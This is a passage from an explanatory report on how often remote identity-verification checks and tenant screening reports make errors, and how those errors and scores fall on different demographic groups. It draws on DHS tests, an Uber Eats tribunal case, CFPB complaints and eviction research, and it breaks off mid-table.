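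Systems performed best at matching the selfie to the card. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports a median false non-match rate of about 0.2% in the first round, which used 1,633 volunteers and three phone models. More than half of the errors in this step occurred while the software was extracting a face from the card's photograph, before it compared the two images. But one system matched no selfies to cards in the first round, and Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that three of the 16 systems tested in 2025 wrongly rejected more than half of genuine pairs.

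Gaps between groups were mostly small at this step. When DHS controlled how volunteers took their selfies, 44 of 48 combinations of system and phone failed to process selfies less than 1% of the time in every demographic group. With uncontrolled selfies, the number fell to 41, and some combinations made more errors with men, people over 60 and people with the darkest skin. In 2025, a couple of vendors' systems had more trouble extracting the card photographs of some groups than of others. These results suggest that good face matching on a recent phone treats groups fairly evenly, at least for genuine applicants, but that buyers can still choose a product that treats groups less evenly.

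The document check did much worse. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that DHS used 1,000 genuine state-issued cards and 1,000 fakes in the first round, and that performance depended on the phone and on which state had issued the card. DHS advised buyers to choose systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST adopted that figure in its guidelines. Many systems still miss it by a wide margin. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* covers seven systems, one of which rejected more than 97% of genuine cards from Maryland and California yet accepted more than 10% of the fakes. Another rejected only 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. The published results for this step do not divide people into groups. But people with cheaper phones or with cards from some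 states may fail more often, and nobody has checked how much those people overlap with groups that discrimination law protects.

The clearest gap between groups in the DHS tests is by age. An active liveness check asks the user to do something for the camera, while a passive one only analyses the image. In the first round, active checks wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of people aged 46 and over. The gap seems to have persisted, since Paravision, whose passive system did best in 2025, says DHS again found higher error rates among older users in some active systems. Passive checks are often easier to fool. Only one of the 12 passive systems met the standard for stopping attacks in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

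No product in the GSA study fell outside its margin for any age band, but two groups can both be within the margin and still differ widely. If two groups of equal size differ by 11 points, each is 5.5 points from the average, well inside the margins for Badger and Hedgehog.

Arun Vemury, who directs the DHS biometric centre, told reporters that only 5% of more than 3,000 combinations of these parts let genuine people through at least 90% of the time, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025). DHS tested the parts separately, so it presumably calculated the results for the combinations, many of which may not exist as products. But none of GSA's five complete products reached 90%.

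### A courier locked out of work

Failures in actual use are harder to establish, because the operator has the records and outsiders usually have only one person's account. The case of Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black Uber Eats courier in England, is unusual because both sides had to put their versions in writing. The Employment Tribunals' preliminary judgment, *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022), sets out both.

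Uber required couriers to send a selfie through its app from time to time, and either Microsoft's software or human reviewers compared it with the courier's profile picture. On 30 April 2021 Uber told Manjang that it was suspending him permanently for sharing his account. Later that night it told him that he had failed the face check. Manjang replied that the algorithm appeared to be racist and asked for a person to look at the photographs. Uber answered that its decision stood because of continued mismatches.

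Uber gave a different explanation in its defence. Manjang had completed 43 checks since September 2020. He chose the software for 36 and passed them all. He chose human review for the other seven and failed one, in December, when the reviewers decided that a selfie did not match. In late April, Uber's systems flagged four login attempts whose times and places suggested that two people were using the account, and this triggered the suspension. Uber restored the account in September 2021 without telling him. It later recovered the December selfie and concluded that the picture was dark but probably showed Manjang.

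The tribunal refused Uber's request to throw the case out. In a passage published by the couriers' union ADCU, the judge noted that the reasons in Uber's defence were inconsistent with those it had given Manjang at the time. The two sides settled out of court before a full hearing. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports the payment. Uber did not admit liability, according to the slides for *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*, a talk by the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which helped to fund the claim.

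By Uber's own account, it locked Manjang out for four and a half months after probably misjudging a genuine selfie, and gave him the wrong reasons. No tribunal ruled on the allegations that the software was biased and that Uber made him take more checks than white couriers. If Uber's log is accurate, the software passed him 36 times in a row and never failed him. But that record is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, so the log could not show that the software was equally reliable for everyone.

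The case also shows how repeated checks magnify a small error rate. Under the rules Uber described, a second verification failure at any time after the first led to deactivation unless the courier appealed successfully. If such a rule were applied without human review, a courier who took 43 checks, each with an independent 1% chance of a false rejection, would have about a 7% chance of being rejected at least twice and deactivated. At 3% per check, the chance would be about 37%. A threefold gap on a single check would become a fivefold gap in the chance of losing work, so even differences that look trivial in a one-off test are a reason for concern.

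### Identity checks for US benefits

Evidence from American benefit programmes is limited, despite much public argument. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* reports that states adopted online identity checks for unemployment benefits during the pandemic because of fraud, and that the Labor Department's watchdog warned the checks might discriminate. The warning concerned a risk and included no measurement of how many people the checks had wrongly rejected, or who they were.

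GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024) reports that Small Business Administration officials estimated 30–40% of attempts to create a Login.gov account failed. Face recognition did not cause these failures, because Login.gov did not yet compare selfies with ID cards. Officials mentioned that people found the options for a second login factor confusing. The estimate has no breakdown by group, and some of the failed attempts may have been fraudulent. Still, it suggests that a service can lose many people even without comparing faces. GAO has since reported that GSA has taken steps to add remote identity proofing, so selfie errors may now add to these failures.

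### Why operators rarely publish failure rates by group

An operator can count how many people fail its check, but to find the false rejection rate it also has to know how many of those people were genuine. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attempts fail and no impostor gets through. If 250 of the failures were impostors, the product rejected 50 of 750 genuine people, or about 7%. If only 50 were impostors, it rejected 250 of 950, or about 26%. Vemury told Nextgov/FCW that people tend to assume a rejected user is a fraudster, and that it is hard to tell an attack from somebody who gave up. Vendors often depend on their customers to tell them how many genuine people their products block.

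The operator may not have the information needed to break the failure rate down by group. GAO's list of what Login.gov collects from applicants includes date of birth but nothing about race or skin tone, so Login.gov could compare failure rates by age. Even then, an impostor using a stolen identity would count under the victim's age, so the age groups that fraudsters target most would appear to have the worst rates.

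Collecting and keeping more data would help, but it conflicts with privacy. GSA required the vendors in its study to delete participants' data within 24 hours, and Uber said it could not at first review Manjang's December selfie because the photo was no longer available for privacy reasons. SAIC also cites the expense of large tests and the fragmented way companies build these systems. The agency that relies on a check may see very little of it. Labor Department officials told GAO they could not monitor Login.gov authentications in real time.

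Some results are unpublished by choice. DHS withheld its first document results to avoid helping criminals. Vendors have an obvious reason not to publish bad results, and the companies that have identified themselves in the DHS tests, such as Paravision, Shufti and Idemia, did well.

New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs published a test of the government's own service in its *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report*. The system accepted every genuine live selfie from 148 Māori and non-Māori volunteers. The next step, which combines liveness and matching, rejected 0.7%, with no statistically significant difference between groups. If each volunteer made one attempt, 0.7% is one person, and a single rejection is too few to detect even a large difference between groups.

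## How do errors get into tenant screening reports, and how common are they?

Nobody has published an overall error rate for tenant screening reports. A screening company learns that it has attached someone else's court record to an applicant only if the applicant complains or an employee checks the court file, so most measurements come from outsiders. They have found ambiguous or misleading information in about a fifth of eviction court records, and wrong charges on the criminal background checks of 60% of people in a small group.

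### How a stranger's court case gets onto a report

Screening companies generally buy court records in bulk. In a comment to the CFPB on data brokers, Upturn (2023) described contractors who collect records from local courts and pass them to larger brokers, which supply the screening companies. Other records come from police agencies, prison authorities and software that copies public websites. The screening company RealPage disclosed that it paid a broker 22 cents for court records, compared with $7 to verify them by hand.

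Court files often lack the details needed to tell two people apart. LegalGen, which sells an eviction search, cites the "limited identifiers on evictions" and says it compares the first and last name, house number and postal code in a case with the applicant's name and past addresses. This fairly careful rule could still confuse a father and son who share a name and a home, and it would miss a case at an address that the applicant's file doesn't list.

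Matching by name alone produces many more false matches than matching by name and date of birth. Suppose a county's courts hold 140,000 eviction filings from the past seven years, and 1 adult in 10,000 has the same full name as the applicant. If landlords sue people with that name as often as they sue anyone else, about 14 of the filings will be against people with that name. A company that also required the same date of birth would attach a stranger's case to only about 1 in 1,300 such applicants, because a fifty-year span contains about 18,000 birth dates. If only 1 adult in a million had the applicant's name, matching by name alone would turn up a stranger's case in about one search in seven. The errors therefore fall more heavily on communities where many people share a few surnames.

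Some companies also run "wildcard" searches, which accept part of a name. A clerk may have misspelled or abbreviated the name, and an exact search would miss the case. But a search for "A Miller" will return Amy, Andrew and Alice Miller. The CFPB blamed both practices for complaints about other people's records appearing in reports, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB highlights accuracy problems in two reports on tenant background screening reports* (2022). A year earlier, the CFPB had taken the position that matching by name alone is illegal under the FCRA.

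Anna Miller, a hypothetical applicant, applies for an apartment in 2026. She has never lost an eviction case. A screening company searches for "A Miller" and finds a 2023 eviction judgment against Amy Miller, who lives in the same county. The court file has no date of birth that could rule out the match, so the company's software adds the judgment to Anna's report.

### Stale, repeated and mislabelled records

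A record can belong to the right person but be too old to report. The FCRA lets companies report eviction records for seven years, but courts and private databases may keep them for much longer, according to Network for Public Health Law's *Limiting Public Access to Eviction Records* (2025). A company that doesn't delete old entries will go on reporting them. According to GAO, federal agencies alleged in a 2020 lawsuit that the screening company AppFolio had used eviction and arrest records more than seven years old.

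Sealed cases can also appear on reports, because sealing a case removes it from public view but doesn't delete the copies brokers have already made. In its guidance on sealing laws, Upturn recommends sealing cases automatically at filing, because companies often copy the records before a later order takes effect. Anna's landlord sued her by mistake in 2020. The judge dismissed the case, and the court sealed it the following year, but a broker had copied the filing within a week of the lawsuit, so it is on her report.

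Duplicates arise when a company merges several databases. The same case may have a differently formatted case number in each, and software that looks for exact repeats will keep every copy. Companies also sometimes list several charges from one incident as separate incidents, according to Upturn. *Class action accuses HR-Revolution of inaccurate employee background reporting* (Romero, 2026) describes a lawsuit over an employment check that allegedly listed the same charges twice. The woman it covered had to leave her job the same day. The allegation is unproven and concerns a different kind of report, but tenant screening companies combine court data in the same way.

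Offence labels can be wrong because every jurisdiction names its offences differently. Companies sort them into a few standard categories, such as "traffic" or "felony", and Upturn says this process is known to introduce errors. The background check company Checkr advertises a machine-learning classifier to do this, which reduces the time its staff spend on review. In 2022 Anna paid a fine for walking her dog without a leash. Her town treats this as an infraction, a minor violation below the level of a crime, but the software doesn't recognise the local code and labels it a misdemeanour.

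The last gap is that reports can omit a case's outcome. A landlord's filing creates a record on the first day, but the result comes weeks or months later, often in a separate document. If the broker doesn't return for it, the report shows an eviction case without a result. Planetizen (2021) describes a renter called Jessica whose late payments, ranging from under $100 to just over $300, led to several filings. Her landlord's lawyers later withdrew them or marked them as satisfied, and she never entered a courtroom, but the filings remained on her record. Criminal records can also lack outcomes. Upturn cites a 2013 finding that half of the FBI's records lacked the final result of the case, even though about a third of felony arrests end without a conviction.

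Anna was also four days late with her rent in 2024. Her landlord filed a case and withdrew it when she paid. Her report shows the filing twice, from two databases, and neither entry includes the withdrawal.

### Five entries become one score

Suppose the landlord uses a scoring tool that starts each applicant at 100 points and recommends anyone who keeps at least 70. The tool ignores infractions and any eviction case recorded as dropped or lost by the landlord who filed it.

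| Entry on Anna's report | What went wrong | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction judgment, 2023 | Another person's case | 30 |
| Eviction filing, 2020, no outcome | Dismissed and sealed | 15 |
| Eviction filing, 2024, no outcome | Withdrawn | 15 |
| Eviction filing, 2024, no outcome | Duplicate of the same withdrawn case | 15 |
| Misdemeanour, 2022 | An infraction | 20 |

Anna scores 5, but she would score 100 if her records were correct. The judgment against Amy Miller is the most obvious mistake, but removing it would only raise Anna's score to 35. She would need at least three of the five entries corrected to reach 70.

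Companies don't publish their formulas, so this formula is only an illustration, and some real tools are harsher. Upturn found examples in which a single record appears to have made an applicant ineligible. In one, CoreLogic told a property manager that it had found disqualifying records based on an arrest, without saying what the offence was or how the case had ended.

### What complaints and lawsuits can tell us

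The *Tenant Background Checks Market Report*, one of two reports on tenant screening that the CFPB published in November 2022, covers 17 companies. The CFPB chose them by how prominent they seemed in sources that included industry analyses, consumer complaints and recent lawsuits, so a company could be included partly because people had sued it. The bureau concluded that many companies appeared to include too many criminal and eviction records because of automated matching, but it did not check a sample of their reports against court files. Although the report is good evidence of how errors arise, since a company's own description of its matching method is hard to dispute, it can't show how often they arise.

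The other report, *Consumer Snapshot*, used about 26,700 complaints that renters sent to the bureau between January 2019 and September 2022, together with focus groups of 44 renters. More than 17,200 of the complaints, or 64%, alleged incorrect information. (The CFPB's press release has lower counts, more than 24,000 and 16,000, but the share is still about two thirds.)

Two thirds is the share among the 26,700 people who complained, not among all tenant screening reports. People whose reports were correct had little reason to complain, so most complaints might be about errors even if only 1 report in 10,000 contained one.

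The number of complaints doesn't help much in estimating the error rate either. The 17,200 complaints average about 4,600 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that landlords order 10 million reports a year. If 1% are wrong, that is 100,000 reports, and about 1 affected renter in 22 complains. If 20% are wrong, that is 2 million, and about 1 in 435 complains. Both complaint rates are believable, since many renters never see their report or receive the notice that would lead them to it. Some complaints will also be mistaken, because renters may dispute a record that is accurate but unfair, and some may be repeats from the same renter.

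For the same reason, the rise from about 300 complaints a month in January 2019 to almost 700 in September 2022 might reflect more errors, more screening or wider knowledge that the bureau takes complaints. The focus groups were far too small to establish a rate, but they and the complaints revealed that some renters who had tried to correct their reports found the same wrong information on later ones.

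Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Purported Problems With Tenant Background Checks* (2022), a law firm's commentary, objected that the CFPB had relied largely on marketing materials, lawsuits and enforcement actions. It also accused the CFPB and the FTC of often giving no weight to the interests of the people who use the reports. The objection about sources is fair when it comes to how common errors are, but it doesn't refute what the CFPB said about matching methods.

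In its 2025 study of property technology, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) stated that tenant screening reports "often contain inaccurate information", citing the same complaints to the CFPB as evidence. GAO also interviewed three screening companies, a sample it says it cannot generalise from, but did not test any reports. Citing GAO and the CFPB as separate evidence of a high error rate therefore counts the same complaints twice.

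Lawsuits provide more detail on individual cases. The news site The Markup and *The New York Times* investigated the industry in 2020, and The Markup's *How We Investigated the Tenant Screening Industry* (2020) describes their method. The reporters asked 88 public housing authorities for their screening contracts. Of the 67 that responded, 46 used for-profit companies. The reporters then picked about two dozen companies and searched federal court records for consumer lawsuits filed against them since 2010. Some of the larger companies had faced hundreds or thousands of cases, so the reporters wrote a program to find complaints containing words such as "landlord" or "rent". They read several hundred complaints and kept about 150 that concerned tenant screening.

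The Markup describes this collection of lawsuits as "qualitative rather than a quantitative database". It leaves out renters who never sued, and nearly all the concluded cases were settled, so courts seldom ruled on whether the record was false. Its most useful evidence may be testimony from screening company employees, who said in some of the lawsuits that they preferred to include any possible match, according to Upturn's account of the investigation. The employees had nothing to gain from saying so, and their testimony agrees with what the CFPB inferred from outside the companies.

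### Studies that checked the records

Measuring errors directly requires something reliable to compare a record with. In *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records*, Porton, Gromis and Desmond (2021) measured errors in court data by examining how the records fitted together. They collected more than 3.6 million eviction records from 12 states, about as many cases as American landlords file in a year, according to an estimate cited by Liao, Lodermeier and colleagues.

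NLIHC's *New Research Shows Eviction Record Inaccuracies Can Skew Eviction Rates* (2020) describes a study that checked eviction records for four problems. A case was unresolved if its outcome was missing, opaque if its outcome was recorded but unclear, duplicate if it appeared more than once, and serial if the landlord had filed repeatedly against the same tenant at the same property. On average, 22% of records had at least one of these problems, with rates ranging from 7.4% in Connecticut to 46.6% in South Carolina.

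When a landlord files against a tenant every time the rent is late, each filing really happened, but the record is still counted as inaccurate. These serial cases mislead because they look like several evictions when the tenant may never have moved out. They made up 43% of South Carolina's records, and only about 4% had another problem without also being serial, so the state's 46.6% inaccuracy rate arguably overstates how often its courts record something false. For a renter, though, the effect can be the same, since a tool that deducts points for each filing will count all of them.

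Removing the misleading cases lowered South Carolina's eviction rate, the number of eviction judgments per renter household, from 21.3% to 11.5%. Across the 12 states, the average fall was 14%. Porton and colleagues found that cases with several tenants or with lawyers were more likely to contain inaccuracies, but that the differences between states were larger than either of these effects. Four states had no unresolved cases, which suggests that they close every case formally or keep open ones out of the data they release. Renters with identical histories can therefore have quite different records depending on the state they lived in.

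The 22% comes from the court's records before anyone had tried to match them to an applicant, so the error rate in tenant screening reports could be higher or lower. A screening company might reduce the errors by merging duplicates and looking up missing outcomes, or it might leave those errors in and add other people's cases, which the study didn't measure.

Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out* describes how criminologists Robert Stewart and Sarah Lageson tested the matching of criminal records to people. They obtained the official New Jersey criminal records of 101 participants, which the state links to people by fingerprint. They then ordered a background check on each participant from an FCRA-regulated company and looked each one up with an unregulated "people search" provider. Both companies matched records by name, alias and date of birth.

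| Error | Regulated company | Unregulated provider |
|---|---|---|
| At least one charge the person did not have | 60% of participants | 50% |
| At least one of the person's charges missing | 90% | 92% |

One participant had two drug convictions from decades earlier. He had once used an alias similar to one used by a man with a long criminal record, and the checks attributed that man's charges, including attempted murder, to him. Stewart said this helped explain why the participant had long struggled to find a decent job.

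The legal duty of accuracy made no visible difference in this study, although two companies and 101 people are too few to compare the regulated and unregulated parts of the industry. The percentages also count people with at least one error, and a person with many charges has many chances of an error. If a company has a 20% chance of missing each of someone's ten charges, there is an 89% chance that it will miss at least one. A company could therefore find most of the charges and still make an error for 90% of people. A renter with no record has no charges to miss, so the only risk is that the report includes a stranger's charges. The study is strong evidence that checks on people with criminal records are unreliable, but it provides little evidence about the typical rental applicant.

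The official records are also an imperfect check. A state's file covers only that state, so a genuine conviction elsewhere could look like a false entry unless the researchers allowed for it.

### The cost of missing a record

Industry representatives told GAO that screening protects owners from missed rent and from fraud, such as forged pay stubs or false names. From that perspective, the missing charges are the worrying part of Stewart and Lageson's results. Screening companies compete on how complete their records are. RentPrep's *Coverage & Compliance Matter in Tenant Screening* warns landlords that TransUnion, a much larger rival, returns no criminal records from 20 states. This is a marketing claim, but it shows that vendors expect landlords to pay for broader coverage.

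In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 50 have eviction records. A loose matching rule finds all 50 but also attaches strangers' records to 40 other applicants. A strict rule makes only 2 false matches but finds only 30 of the 50, so it spares 38 people a false record and misses 20 real ones. Suppose that 4 of those 20 applicants go on to default, costing their landlords $5,000 each, and that only 1 of the 20 tenants who would otherwise have had those homes would have defaulted. The strict rule then costs landlords a net $15,000, or $15 per application. Small landlords may find even one default hard to absorb.

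But the entire $15 comes from the assumption that people with eviction records default four times as often as other people. If they default no more often, missing their records costs nothing. The CFPB knew of no objective validation of the companies' risk scores.

Companies can also search loosely and then check the matches by hand. At RealPage's figure of $7 a record, verifying one record for each of the 90 people the loose rule flags would cost $630, or 63 cents per application. Renters commonly pay $35 or more to apply, according to a Zillow study that Upturn cites. Verification would take time, and it can't help when the court file has no date of birth or address to check, but its price doesn't look like a good reason to leave so many matches unchecked.

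### Is there an error rate for the industry?

No public measurement covers the whole tenant screening industry. Its size is also uncertain. Upturn cites two counts of background check companies in the United States, about 1,270 and more than 4,000, and both include companies that screen only job applicants. In February 2023, three months after the CFPB's reports, the FTC and the CFPB were still asking the public about potential inaccuracies in the criminal and eviction records that landlords use, according to Sheppard Mullin's *CFPB, FTC Seek Public Comment on Tenant Background Checks*.

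A proper study would recruit a random sample of renters, order reports on each from several companies, and compare every entry with the original court file and the renter's own account. Getting the court files would be a large part of the difficulty. Law360's *Eviction Case Data Often Inaccessible, Inconsistent* reports that researchers at the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, could not get eviction records in some states and found them inconsistent in others. Researchers would have to find and read many of the files locally, one at a time.

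For now, the best guess is that errors are common in reports on renters who have any court history or a common name, and much rarer in reports on other renters. Companies could cheaply make this estimate more precise by publishing how many disputes they receive and how many end in a correction. Those figures would still leave out errors in reports that renters never saw.

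## Do tenant screening errors and scores weigh more on some groups?

Tenant screening can put a group at a disadvantage in two ways. Screening companies may match the group's members to strangers' records more often, or the members may have more genuine records. In *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs*, Karpinski (2025) writes that screening programs return incorrect, outdated or misleading information, which landlords use to reject Black and Latino renters disproportionately. Researchers have measured large racial gaps in genuine eviction records, but the evidence that mismatches affect some groups more is mostly indirect and comes from surnames.

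### How many people share a name?

The CFPB argued in its 2021 opinion, *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures*, that matching by name alone probably causes more errors for Hispanic, Asian and Black people, because each of those groups has less variety in surnames. In the 2010 census, 26 surnames covered a quarter of the Hispanic population, compared with 319 for a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population. The CFPB withdrew the opinion in May 2025.

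The Washington Times (2026) reports the same pattern in the 2020 census. The last column below is a quarter of each group's population divided by the number of surnames, which gives the average number of members who share each of those names.

| Group | Surnames that cover a quarter of the group | Group members per surname |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 35 | about 440,000 |
| Black | 50 | about 200,000 |
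| White | 334 | about 140,000 |
| Asian | 45 | about 110,000 |

The CFPB's argument is strongest for Hispanic people, who have both the fewest common surnames and the most people sharing each one. It is weaker for Asian people. A nationwide search will find strangers in proportion to how many people share the name, and the United States had only about 20 million Asian residents in 2020, compared with 192 million non-Hispanic white residents. Clustering would matter more in a search of one county with a large Asian population. The table probably understates the problem for Black people, because many white people are also named Williams or Johnson.

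Companies usually search for a full name, though, and the tables in the Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) list first and last names separately, so they don't show how often people in each group share a full name. An estimate that the CFPB cited is consistent with the surname data: Maria Garcia, Maria Rodriguez, Maria Hernandez and Maria Martinez were among the 13 most common full names in the country, each shared by more than 25,000 people. First names also vary less among men. The Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026) reports that 16% of men have one of the ten most common male names, while just under 8% of women have one of the ten most common female names, so men probably share their full names with more people.

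### From a shared name to a false record

Sharing a name can harm an applicant only if a namesake has a record. Suppose that 2% of people have an eviction filing and that a company matches by name alone. For an applicant with 5 namesakes in the area searched, the chance that at least one has a filing is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. For an applicant with 50 namesakes, it is 64%.

A date of birth shrinks both figures. The table assumes that namesakes' birth dates fall evenly across 50 years.

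| What the company compares | Chance of a stranger's filing, 5 namesakes | Chance of a stranger's filing, 50 namesakes |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 9.6% | 64% |
| Name and year of birth | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Name and full date of birth | about 1 in 180,000 | about 1 in 18,000 |

Matching on full date of birth as well as name shrinks the gap between the two applicants' chances of getting a stranger's record from 54 percentage points to almost nothing. However, the applicant with more namesakes is then ten times as likely to get one, up from about seven times under name-only matching.

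Many people share a full name and partial birth date with someone else. Pettigrew and Komisarchik (2017), in *Pence's voter fraud commission will almost certainly 'find' thousands of duplicate registrations*, compared a file of more than 150 million US voter registrations with itself. A randomly chosen voter had a 58.6% chance of sharing a full name and decade of birth with another voter. The chance fell to 36.2% using the year of birth and 13.6% using the month and year. They didn't break the results down by race, and voter files leave out non-citizens, so the comparison can't settle the CFPB's claim.

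The file also cannot show how often strangers share a name and a complete date of birth, because Pettigrew and Komisarchik built it so that no two records did. This must happen regularly with very common names. The file contained 12,553 people called Maria Rodriguez. If their birth dates fell evenly across the 82 years from 1918 to 1999, about a third of them would share a complete date of birth with another Maria Rodriguez. At a 2% filing rate, about 0.8% would share one with a Maria Rodriguez who had an eviction filing. That risk is small, but about 150 times the risk for the applicant with 50 namesakes.

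The calculations also assume that all namesakes are equally likely to have a filing. But names are linked to race, so members of a group with many filings will tend to have namesakes with many filings. If the filing rate among an applicant's namesakes were 4% instead of 2%, name-only matching would find a stranger's filing 18% of the time with 5 namesakes and 87% of the time with 50. Members of groups with more filings can therefore also be wrongly matched to other people's filings more often.

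The Markup (2021) reported that name-matching systems also have more trouble with people who use two surnames, as many Latinos do. Marco Fernandez, who works for the US military and has a top-secret clearance, sued the screening company RentGrow after he was initially refused an apartment. According to The Markup's account of the lawsuit, his screening report included information about Mario Fernandez Santana, a man in Mexico with a different date of birth who was on a federal watch list for suspected terrorists or drug traffickers.

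Common surnames can also cause missed matches, because a more cautious system gives less weight to agreement on them and may then fail to link people to their own records. *Describing the linkages of the immigration, refugees and citizenship Canada permanent resident data*, a study of government records in Ontario, found some of the lowest linkage rates among East Asian immigrants and attributed this to common surnames such as Lee, Li and Kim. In tenant screening, a missed eviction record would usually help the applicant. Surname clustering makes false records more likely under loose matching rules, but the size of the increase depends on each company's rule, and there appears to be no published count of false records by group.

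### Who has an eviction record?

The gap in genuine eviction records is much better documented. Court files don't list race, so researchers have had to estimate it. Hepburn, Louis and Desmond (2020), in *Racial and Gender Disparities among Evicted Americans*, inferred the race and sex of 4.1 million defendants from their names and addresses. Graetz, Gershenson and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive demographic profile of the US evicted population*, linked court records to people's own answers in Census Bureau surveys. Hartley (2026), in *Preliminary Analysis*, estimated the figures for 2025 in the places tracked by Princeton University's Eviction Lab, home to about a third of US renter households.

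| Study | Period | People counted | Black share of renters | Black share of people facing a filing | White share of renters | White share of people facing a filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepburn and colleagues | 2012–16 | Named defendants | 19.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% | 42.7% |
| Graetz and colleagues | 2007–16 | Everyone in the household | 18.6% | 51.1% | 50.5% | 26.3% |
| Hartley | 2025 | Named defendants | 28% | 39% | 45% | 37% |

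All three studies use the Eviction Lab's data, so their agreement on the direction of the gap does not independently confirm the court records. The size of the gap varies partly because inferring race from a name and a neighbourhood misclassifies some people. Graetz and colleagues say this may make the gap look smaller than it is. Their own method has a different weakness, since they could link only about 65% of the court records to a person.

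They also counted children and other adults in the household, but a screening company can find only the people the landlord named in the case, who made up 3.2 million of the 7.6 million people who faced eviction in an average year. For tenant screening, the studies of named defendants therefore cover the right people but probably understate the racial gap among them.

Hepburn and colleagues found annual eviction filing rates of 6.2% for Black renters, 3.6% for Latino renters, 3.4% for white renters and 2.4% for Asian renters. Latino renters had a slightly lower rate of eviction judgments than white renters. These national figures don't support the claim advocates made to GAO that Hispanic renters were overrepresented in housing court as well. Hispanic renters thus appear to be most exposed to mistaken matches, and Black renters to accurate records, although some cities will differ from the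 national pattern.

Differences between men and women are smaller, but screening can enlarge them. Graetz and colleagues found that Black women and Black men lived in households facing eviction at fairly similar rates, but that landlords named the women in filings more often. After the same eviction, a woman may have a court record while the man who lived with her has none. Each year, 10.4% of adult renters living with a child faced an eviction filing, compared with 5.0% of those without. The Fair Housing Act covers families with children.

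The size of the racial gap depends on which eviction record a landlord uses. Figures from Graetz and colleagues imply that a Black renter was about 5.3 times as likely as a white renter to face a filing in a given year, and about 3.7 times as likely to receive an eviction judgment. A landlord who considered only judgments would reject fewer people overall and would still reject Black applicants disproportionately, but by a smaller margin.

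### Criminal records, debts and credit scores

Rules against criminal records also tend to exclude Black men most, because US prisons hold Black adults at about five times the rate of white adults and more than nine in ten prisoners are men. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) includes a 2018 lawsuit alleging that CoreLogic's screening tool CrimSAFE disproportionately affected Black and Latino applicants. Imprisonment rates are only a rough guide to what a landlord sees, because a screening report may also list arrests, dismissed charges and minor offences.

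Credit scores, which landlords may treat as a measure of financial risk, are lower on average for Black and Hispanic Americans than for white Americans. Some debt records also differ by race even when the risk looks the same. *Racial Disparities in Debt Collection* (2019) examined court judgments over unpaid debts between 2004 and 2013 and found more of them in Black communities. Credit scores explained little of the gap, and using a deep-learning score that predicted default better did not narrow it. The study compared communities, so it doesn't show that any particular judgment was unjustified.

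Those judgments matter more in tenant screening than in ordinary credit reporting. In July 2017, the three national credit bureaus began requiring court records to include a name, an address and either a Social Security number or a date of birth, and in April 2018 they stopped including civil judgments. The CFPB noted that other reporting companies continued to include them. A tenant screening report may therefore contain a debt judgment that is not in the same person's credit report.

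### Do the records predict unpaid rent?

Even if all of these figures are correct, the records could still be useful to landlords. There is little published evidence on whether they predict unpaid rent, and in 2022 the CFPB knew of no objective validation of the screening companies' risk scores.

An eviction filing probably has some predictive value, since landlords often file because a tenant is behind on the rent. But whether a tenant who pays a few days late gets a court record also depends on the landlord. Hartley found that landlords in the Atlanta area filed 25 cases per 100 renter households in 2025, compared with 5 per 100 in New York City. In the Albuquerque and South Bend areas, more than half of all filings came from 100 buildings.

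The same eviction filing could be less informative for one group than for another. Hepburn and colleagues found that Black and Latino renters were more likely to face repeated filings at the same address, a practice that landlords often use to collect rent. If Black renters more often live in buildings whose owners go to court quickly, a filing against a Black applicant will be weaker evidence of future nonpayment than a filing against a white one. Nobody appears to have tested this with rent payment data, but it could make a score less accurate for Black renters even if every record in it were correct.

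### What a score misses about a housing voucher

Renters with housing vouchers are a clearer case where a score may measure the wrong thing. Under the federal voucher programme, a low-income household typically pays about 30% of its income towards the rent, and the local housing authority pays most or all of the rest directly to the landlord.

If a household with a housing voucher earns $1,500 a month and rents an apartment for $1,800, it would pay $450 and the housing authority would pay $1,350. A landlord who requires income of three times the full rent would reject the household for earning less than $5,400, although it earns more than three times its own share. If the household stopped paying, the landlord would still receive three quarters of the rent. A score based on credit history has a similar flaw if it ignores the voucher. Old debts may show that the household struggled to pay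 full rent on a small income, but with the voucher it no longer has to.

Renters with vouchers made this argument in a lawsuit against the screening company SafeRent. Credit history still matters, because a tenant who never pays a $450 share costs the landlord $5,400 a year, plus the expense of an eviction, and the authority can stop its payments if the household breaks the programme's rules. But a score calculated as if the tenant owed all $1,800 overstates the landlord's exposure fourfold. In principle, the remedy is simple. A company could use the tenant's share in its income test and check whether its credit factors predict nonpayment among voucher holders at all.

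Software can also exclude voucher holders before anyone computes a score. *Bridging Research Gaps* lists a 2024 complaint to HUD in which fair housing groups alleged that the software company Tenant Turner stopped voucher holders from scheduling viewings, and that this discriminated by race. The complaint concerns an explicit rule, so testing a score's accuracy would not resolve it. The racial effect would depend on who holds vouchers in the area.

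### Unequal rejections from an equally accurate score

If a score rejects more people from one group, it might be less accurate for that group, or the group might have more applicants who would miss rent. We can't tell which from the rejection rates alone. Suppose a score sorts 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and we somehow know who would have missed rent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
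| Score recommends rejection | 100 | 300 |
| Of those, would miss rent | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) |
| Score recommends acceptance | 900 | 700 |
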